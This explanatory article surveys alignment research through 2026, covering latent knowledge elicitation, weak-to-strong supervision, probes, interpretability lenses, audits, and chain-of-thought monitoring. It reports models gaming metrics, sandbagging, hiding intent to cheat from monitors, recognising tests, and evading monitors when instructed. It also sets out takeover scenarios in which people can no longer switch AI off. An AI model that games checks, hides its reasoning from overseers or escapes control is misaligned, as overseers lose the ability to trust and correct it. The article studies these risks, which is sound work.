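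Irving has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 29 June 2026, he said that the leading AI companies all have roughly the same plan: train a model to have a good character, use some form of scalable oversight so that models can help to supervise one another as they improve, and monitor the results closely. "I think that could work," he said, but added that he knew of no strong argument that it would.

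Irving used the career of Lyndon Johnson to explain why he still sees promise in setting capable systems against each other. As majority leader of the United States Senate, Johnson could decide when to call a vote, so he watched senators leave the chamber and called it when those who remained would give him a majority. Irving thinks an equally skilful rival who told everyone what Johnson was doing would have taken away much of his advantage. The comparison assumes that the rival wants to expose Johnson. Irving and his colleagues had warned in 2018 that a debater might tamper with the computer running the debate so that both sides won every time, which would leave its opponent with no reason to object.

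Irving's main doubt is whether AI systems will still behave well once they are more capable than their supervisors. All the existing evidence comes from less capable systems, and he is less confident than many people in the companies that good behaviour will carry over. He told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, which its developers had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Sparrow's developers could see the problem and retrain the model, but people may not recognise the equivalent failure in a system whose work they can't judge. Resolution therefore plans to study what happens when systems overtake their supervisors, using mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the change. Irving would also welcome a proof that some method can't work, since companies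 would then know to abandon it and would have a reason to slow down.

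## 2021 to 2026: finding out what a stronger model knows

In a debate, the judge relies on an opponent to point out what she has missed. But a model more capable than its judge may have worked out the fact she needs, so people could try to get it from the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, explained why this is difficult in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes an imaginary high-security building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks and defences. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

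Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. To predict the camera's video correctly, the system has to account for the interference, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere in its calculations. The system "knows" the diamond is gone only in this sense. If people could extract the information, they could reject the sequence without understanding how the theft worked.

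They could also install more cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a good enough planner might find a plan that defeats them all at once.

### Why human labels are not enough

The obvious solution is to add a component, which ARC calls the *reporter*, that answers questions about what the system has worked out. Developers could train it on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in complicated ones.

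The trouble is that training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* takes the system's own picture of events and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Suppose somebody asks each of them whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

| Case | Diamond | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
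|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: quiet night | In place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft | Gone | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Later: complicated theft | Gone | Diamond | No | Yes |

Developers have reliable labels only for cases like the first two, and both reporters match those labels perfectly. Training adjusts a network to bring its answers closer to the labels, and this does not favour the truthful reporter, however many labels of the same kind developers add.

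Mistakes by the labellers make the problem worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels but the direct translator disagrees with 20, so training would favour the human simulator.

The direct translator does have one apparent advantage. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating that answer might take less calculation than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but point out that the system may describe the world in different terms from people. It might record what is at every point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". Translation is easy in this case but could be much harder for a system whose concepts have no close human equivalent.

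ARC was looking for a training method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible system for which it fails. This procedure shows that training on human labels can't guarantee a truthful reporter, but not how often training would produce a human simulator in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that starts from two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and the other with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

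### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied part of the problem with an experiment. They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They first trained the small model on correct answers. They then had it label new examples and trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

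They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 72% and 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student accuracy equals the weak accuracy and 1 if it equals the ceiling.

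A student can surpass its teacher because it already knew a great deal before it saw the teacher's labels. Suppose a novice sorts tax returns into sound and faulty ones, makes many mistakes, and gives the sorted returns to an experienced accountant. She may recognise the distinction he was trying to make and apply it better than he did. She could also learn to predict how he sorts returns, including his mistakes, which would make her a human simulator.

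Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training had taken very different amounts of computation. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best refinements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Clear gains from using models of intermediate size |
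| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Still far from the ceiling |

The refinement that worked well on the language tasks rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. For chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on. This method barely helped on the language tasks and didn't help at all on the third task.

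The third task is the most relevant to control, because the reward model performs it in RLHF. Burns and his colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

Their results are mixed on what happens as the student gets stronger. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on the chess puzzles. They also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, however, it often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but the researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that a strong student is limited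 by the quality of its teacher and by how closely training makes it fit the teacher's labels.

Burns and his colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy. A small model's errors may be difficult for a large model to imitate, but human errors will probably be easy for a superhuman model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The experiments also tested human abilities, which appear throughout the models' training text. Knowledge that no human has may be harder to bring out. Both differences suggest that the experiments were easier than the real problem. Nobody could calculate the PGR for a task beyond human ability, because establishing the ceiling requires correct answers.

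### Learning without a teacher

If the strong model already has the right concept, perhaps it doesn't need a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called *internal coherence maximisation*, in which a model labels a set of examples itself and then trains on its own labels. A search procedure looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

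score = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

The model calculates the first part by estimating how likely each label is, given all the others. The number α sets the weight of this part. Without the second part, the model could label every answer true, which would make each label easy to predict from the rest. The second part prevents this because, for example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

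This method matched training on correct labels in a test of mathematical solutions and in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It beat training on ordinary people's labels at judging which answers were helpful and harmless. In another test, the models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, and the model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as often as one trained on correct labels.

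Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model. The model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model.

The TruthfulQA result counts somewhat against the worry about human simulators, since a model that only repeated popular beliefs would have done badly. But many people knew the correct answers to those questions, and the answers had appeared in print. In the vault example, a model would have to prefer its own conclusion to what every available person would say.

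On TruthfulQA, the method came closer to matching the results of training on correct labels when the model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than when it had 8 billion. This suggests that the method improves as models become more capable, at least while the concept people want remains the most prominent one.

The highest PGR so far comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. The paper reports that two of the human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat answers. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five more days. (The next section discusses AI systems that help to build their successors.)

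In one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, the student uses the teacher's labels without simply copying them. The method assumes that the teacher's reliability varies with the example. Suppose the student initially thinks there is a 10% chance that answer A is better, and the teacher chooses A. If teachers are right 70% of the time on examples like this, whichever answer is better, the chance that A is better rises to only 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%. If they are right 95% of the time, it rises to 68%. The student then trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's raw labels.

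These results did not transfer reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming. The second-best method made programming results worse. The student in the original experiments had only 4 billion parameters. When Wen, Qiu and their colleagues tried the witness method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

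A high PGR can also be misleading. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, which would have scored well but provided no evidence about how to supervise a stronger model.

### How a probe works

People can also look for the answer in the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In the smaller model that Wen and his colleagues used, the list has 4,096 entries. A *linear probe* multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, if activations had only two entries and the weights were 2 and −1, an activation of (3, 1) would give 5 and an activation of (1, 4) would give −2. If the totals are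 usually positive for true statements and negative for false ones, people can use the probe to tell them apart.

Researchers can find the weights by training on statements they already know to be true or false. For instance, they might use simple comparisons between numbers and hope that the probe also works on difficult mathematical solutions. ARC's objection applies here, because the weights may pick out what people would believe, which matches the truth in all the easy cases.

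In 2022, Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong work, and his colleagues published a way to train a probe without labels, called *contrast-consistent search*. They presented each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe gives the first version a probability p of being true and the second a probability q, and training reduces the quantity

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second is small when the probe is confident. Lower scores are better. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.8 scores 1.13.

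A probe for the opinion of a character in the text would score just as well as a probe for truth, because a character who agrees with a claim presumably disagrees with its denial. The same is true of a probe for what people in general believe, so the method can't by itself rule out the human simulator.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and several related methods on data designed to bring out such failures. In one test, the text claimed that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematical problem, chosen at random. In another, the methods had to judge whether political statements were accurate, and most detected the speaker's political leaning instead. They also tried training sets of computer commands in which 99% or all were harmless, as they might be in real use,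 and mixtures of mathematical claims with political opinions that have no correct answer.

No method performed reliably on any of these challenges. Averaging several probes, or combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, only partly helped. The models had 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models, so the experiments don't show whether the problem is smaller in larger models.

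Probes may get better at first as models become more capable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that larger models represented the truth of simple factual statements in a form that a linear probe could read. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. But Canavan and colleagues point to properties that are more prominent than truth and that people can't detect. A more capable model will have more of these, and people will have fewer trustworthy examples for checking the probe.

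### Words a model is close to writing

To use a probe, a researcher must first decide what to look for. Some other methods in *interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, are more open-ended. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one such method, the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

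To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation at one layer would affect the activations at the last layer, from which the model's next word is read off. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. Suppose that raising one internal number by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "stolen" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The average increase is 0.2, or 2 for each unit of change. In symbols, the table of average effects for layer ℓ is

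J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to use a word. The researchers can then multiply any activation by this table, convert the result into word scores, and read the words at the top of the list.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified some search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, it still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning, so these words reflect something the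 model uses.

The lens also worked on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. But the researchers already knew how they had trained each model to misbehave, which made suspicious words easier to recognise.

*J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the method works on at least one model other than Claude. Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, usually a word or part of one, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

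In the vault example, the lens would help if the system were inclined to describe the diamond as "stolen" or "fake". It would help less if the system represented the theft only as the positions of thousands of objects. A more capable model might organise its knowledge more clearly, but also have more concepts that people have no words for. The published results don't yet show which effect is stronger.

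### Models that recognise a test

Most evidence about a model's behaviour comes from tests, which are less informative if the model can tell them from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, a company that runs 1,000 of them should expect to see it misbehave once, and might estimate the rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises every test, the company will see no misbehaviour.

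Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by showing models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the result doesn't show how often models do so unprompted.

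The Jacobian lens gives more direct evidence. Using it, Gurnee and colleagues found that the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's internal activity during some safety tests. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. Its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that the situation was invented. Removing part of a model's internal activity can have other effects, so the changed model may not behave as the original would in a real situation.

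Ordinary tests should become less informative as models improve, because more capable models should be better at noticing that a scenario is artificial. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic or by using recordings of real work, as the shutdown experiments did with software developers' conversations. They can also check for internal signs that the model recognises a test, but this works only while those signs remain readable.

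### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these tools would reveal a hidden aim by training a model to have one and asking people to find it. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. For example, it had learned from invented documents that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

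Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data. They examined the model's internal activity, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. With only four teams, the 75% success rate is a rough guide at best, but the difference in access matters because regulators and outside testers often have no more access than the fourth team.

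Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the figure rose to 42%. The agents did worse than the human teams, but companies can run them on far more models.

Other audits have been harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example brought out its hidden ability, but the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

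*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to use a piece of information but deny having it. Even methods that didn't look inside the models could help an auditor guess the secret. But each secret was simple and came from a single round of training. A real unwanted aim might develop gradually over several stages of training, and auditors wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

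Whether audits work on stronger models depends on whether auditors improve faster than the systems they examine. Better AI systems should make better auditors, but they may also be better at recognising an audit, and the auditors might be copies of the model under suspicion. An audit that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if the same auditors have a record of finding similar problems. So far, they have that record only for aims that people planted in models.

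### Reading the written reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained many language models to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Overseers can read it without special tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe it as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who rarely publish a joint position.

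One reason to monitor the chain of thought is that a language model performs only a limited amount of calculation for each word. To solve a problem with many steps, such as adding up a long ledger, it usually has to write down intermediate results, so the writing is part of the calculation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that sufficiently difficult tasks therefore force models to reveal their reasoning.

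A model can do an easy task without writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning it does write may not describe how it reached the answer. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

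In another Anthropic experiment that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so the chain of thought was usually an incomplete account of the model's reasons. But using a hint takes almost no calculation, so these experiments tested the chain of thought where the argument for relying on it is weakest.

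An overseer may also need less than a complete account of what a model knows. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought and about 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the monitored model for writing about its intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Correcting a model based on its chain of thought can therefore make the chain of thought useless as evidence.

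*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking two properties of a model's written reasoning over time. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model can rate both with little compute. High ratings would not prove that the written reasoning led to the answer, but a sudden drop would be a warning to developers that the model was becoming harder to monitor.

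A model's chain of thought will probably become less informative about any given task as models improve, because a model that once needed to write out ten steps may later need only two. It could remain informative about the hardest tasks, since models would still need to write out their reasoning for those. Developers could lose that information too if they change how they train models or adopt designs that do more of the reasoning internally.

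### GPT-6 Astra

The fall in monitorability became a practical problem on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack reported that a fuller account published with the release described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models at most output lengths.

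OpenAI had also instructed the model to avoid detection. It could then deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage that they missed. These results show what the model can do when told to, not that it tries to escape monitoring in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding a second line of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument that difficult tasks force a model to write down its reasoning.

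OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but a company can't easily establish that a model is safer while its chain of thought is becoming less useful for checking.

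Gizmodo pointed out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the researchers who had called the chain of thought fragile a year earlier. OpenAI says that preserving it remains a central goal of its research. It also concluded from the results for Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Probes and the Jacobian lens are candidates, but both have trouble with concepts that people don't recognise.

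Part of the concern about Astra was over its design. According to Fortune (2026), it uses a *looped transformer*, a network that passes information through the same layers more than once and can therefore do more calculation before it writes a word. Safety researchers told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. He warned that even if OpenAI took the design no further, "others might".

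## 2026: AI systems that help to build their successors

Developers are finding their models' reasoning harder to read just as they give those models more of the work of building the next ones. Good expected machines that design better machines to set off an intelligence explosion. In such a loop, now called *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. People can still be part of the loop, and in 2026 they chose the goals while AI systems did a growing part of the rest. Companies publish figures on how much of the work AI does and on how much faster the work goes, and the two are easy to confuse.

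### How much of the work AI does

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's production software. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude, and it may be slightly low because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools produced some of the other lines. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an engineer who fixes a failing training run by changing one number has contributed a single line. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Favaro and Clark say almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

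In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads while people supervise. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in how Claude judges Claude's work would distort the index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached a milestone it had set itself, building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much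 work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a workday to the total. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at directing it. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the latest result does not imply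 that real training runs would become 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair.

Favaro and Clark also looked at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had chosen the wrong next step, and asked models to suggest one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but a company that let them make every decision would probably get worse results.

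### How much faster the work goes

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Taken literally, this would mean that AI assistance was as useful to the company as having every technical employee work at four times the speed, in meetings and in thought as well as in programming. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey because the sample was small and previous METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

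Anthropic was more cautious in its risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in that judgement than before, because the best models now scored too highly on its tests for the tests to measure further improvement. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical that month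 and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

The best outside evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

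The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also matter, because, as thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could still see one jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace.

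Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Some findings unfavourable to Anthropic were still made public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's conclusion that the company's public August report had understated the acceleration.

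### When a feedback loop runs away

Research that goes twice as fast is not yet an explosion. Whether one follows depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let I be their level of capability, starting at 1. A simple model is

dI/dt = I^r

The left side is the speed at which capability improves, and the exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on current capability. If capability doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1 and 2.8 when r is 1.5. Better systems do research faster, but the easy discoveries run out, and r is the net result of both effects.

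When r is 1, the solution is I = e^t. For other values it is I = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)), which gives these results:

| r | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 | Level at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 400 |

If r is below 1, the level keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and when r is 1.5 the level becomes infinite at t = 2. No real system can reach an infinite level, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to slow the growth first. The important question is how far the system would get before that happened.

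It is hard to tell from early measurements which case applies. At t = 0.5 the three cases give levels of 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the differences between them.

To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much faster research goes each time the models improve by a given amount, with staff and computing power held constant. METR's doubling does not measure this. A company could also double its speed by adopting one useful tool, then stay at that speed because the tool never improved. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several innocent explanations for the jump that became visible in the spring, including that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or might have used an unusually large, unsustainable amount of compute for one model. METR later ruled out faster growth in training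 compute as the cause, which weakens the second explanation, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is still growing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These polls are informal and have the same weakness as the earlier ones. METR also found no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop further acceleration. However, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so this finding is weaker evidence for a high r than it would otherwise be.

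### Compute and experiments as a brake

Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress can both occur if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose 55% of the work of improving a model goes 12 times faster and the other 45%, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, goes no faster. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Even if the faster part took no time at all, the whole job would be only 2.2 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it with code, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much.

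Compute could be a harder limit than review. A company can decide to review less, at some risk, but it can't test an idea for training large models without compute. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but they also had much more compute than in 2025, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed.

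Such a cap makes a large difference in the model. Suppose r is 1.5, but limited compute keeps the speed of improvement from exceeding ten times its starting value. Capability reaches about 4.6 just after t = 1 and then rises in a straight line. At t = 1.9 it is about 13, compared with 400 without the cap. Growth is still quick, but people would have time to respond. The cap may rise, because AI systems can find ways to run experiments with less compute and companies are building more data centres.

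### Tallinn's company without people

In 2011 Tallinn predicted that developers would use an early AI as a programmer. In 2026 he went further and described an AI company that automates away its own staff. In the Manifold conversation he said that companies in a cutthroat race want to use whatever their models can do to build the next ones, and that they will replace people who have become the slowest part of the process. Robots could then build and guard the data centres. Tallinn thinks that once the system maintains its own infrastructure, it may no longer need the human economy, just as people do not need to trade with ants.

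He also warned that nobody knows how the future will unfold and that a detailed story like this one is probably not very likely, since each added step could fail. The steps are therefore worth examining separately.

There is good evidence for the first step of the loop, in which AI models help to build new ones. Hindustan Times reported that Tallinn told the BBC this is already happening, and the companies' own figures support his claim. Companies are also under pressure to remove people from the process, because when human review holds up the work, they can save time by reviewing less.

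Removing the last people is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI still have humans choose the research priorities, and the 129 wrong turns and 127 good choices are some evidence of why. Even if models learn to choose well, a company without employees would still have owners, and a court or its electricity supplier could shut it down. It would become self-sustaining only if machines could also make its chips, generate its power and repair both. Better software alone would not provide these abilities, and Favaro and Clark similarly write that recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industrial production works.

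The argument is stronger if it claims only that people might lose the practical ability to unplug the system long before it could survive without them. A hospital can switch off its own electricity, but it won't, because its patients depend on the power. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on one company's AI in the same way, people could still switch it off, but nobody would dare to. Reaching that stage requires only many separate decisions to use a service because it is cheap and good, not robot factories.

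Tallinn told Manifold that, by his estimate, the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy, and less than $1 billion on AI safety research, though he said the second figure depends on what one counts.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

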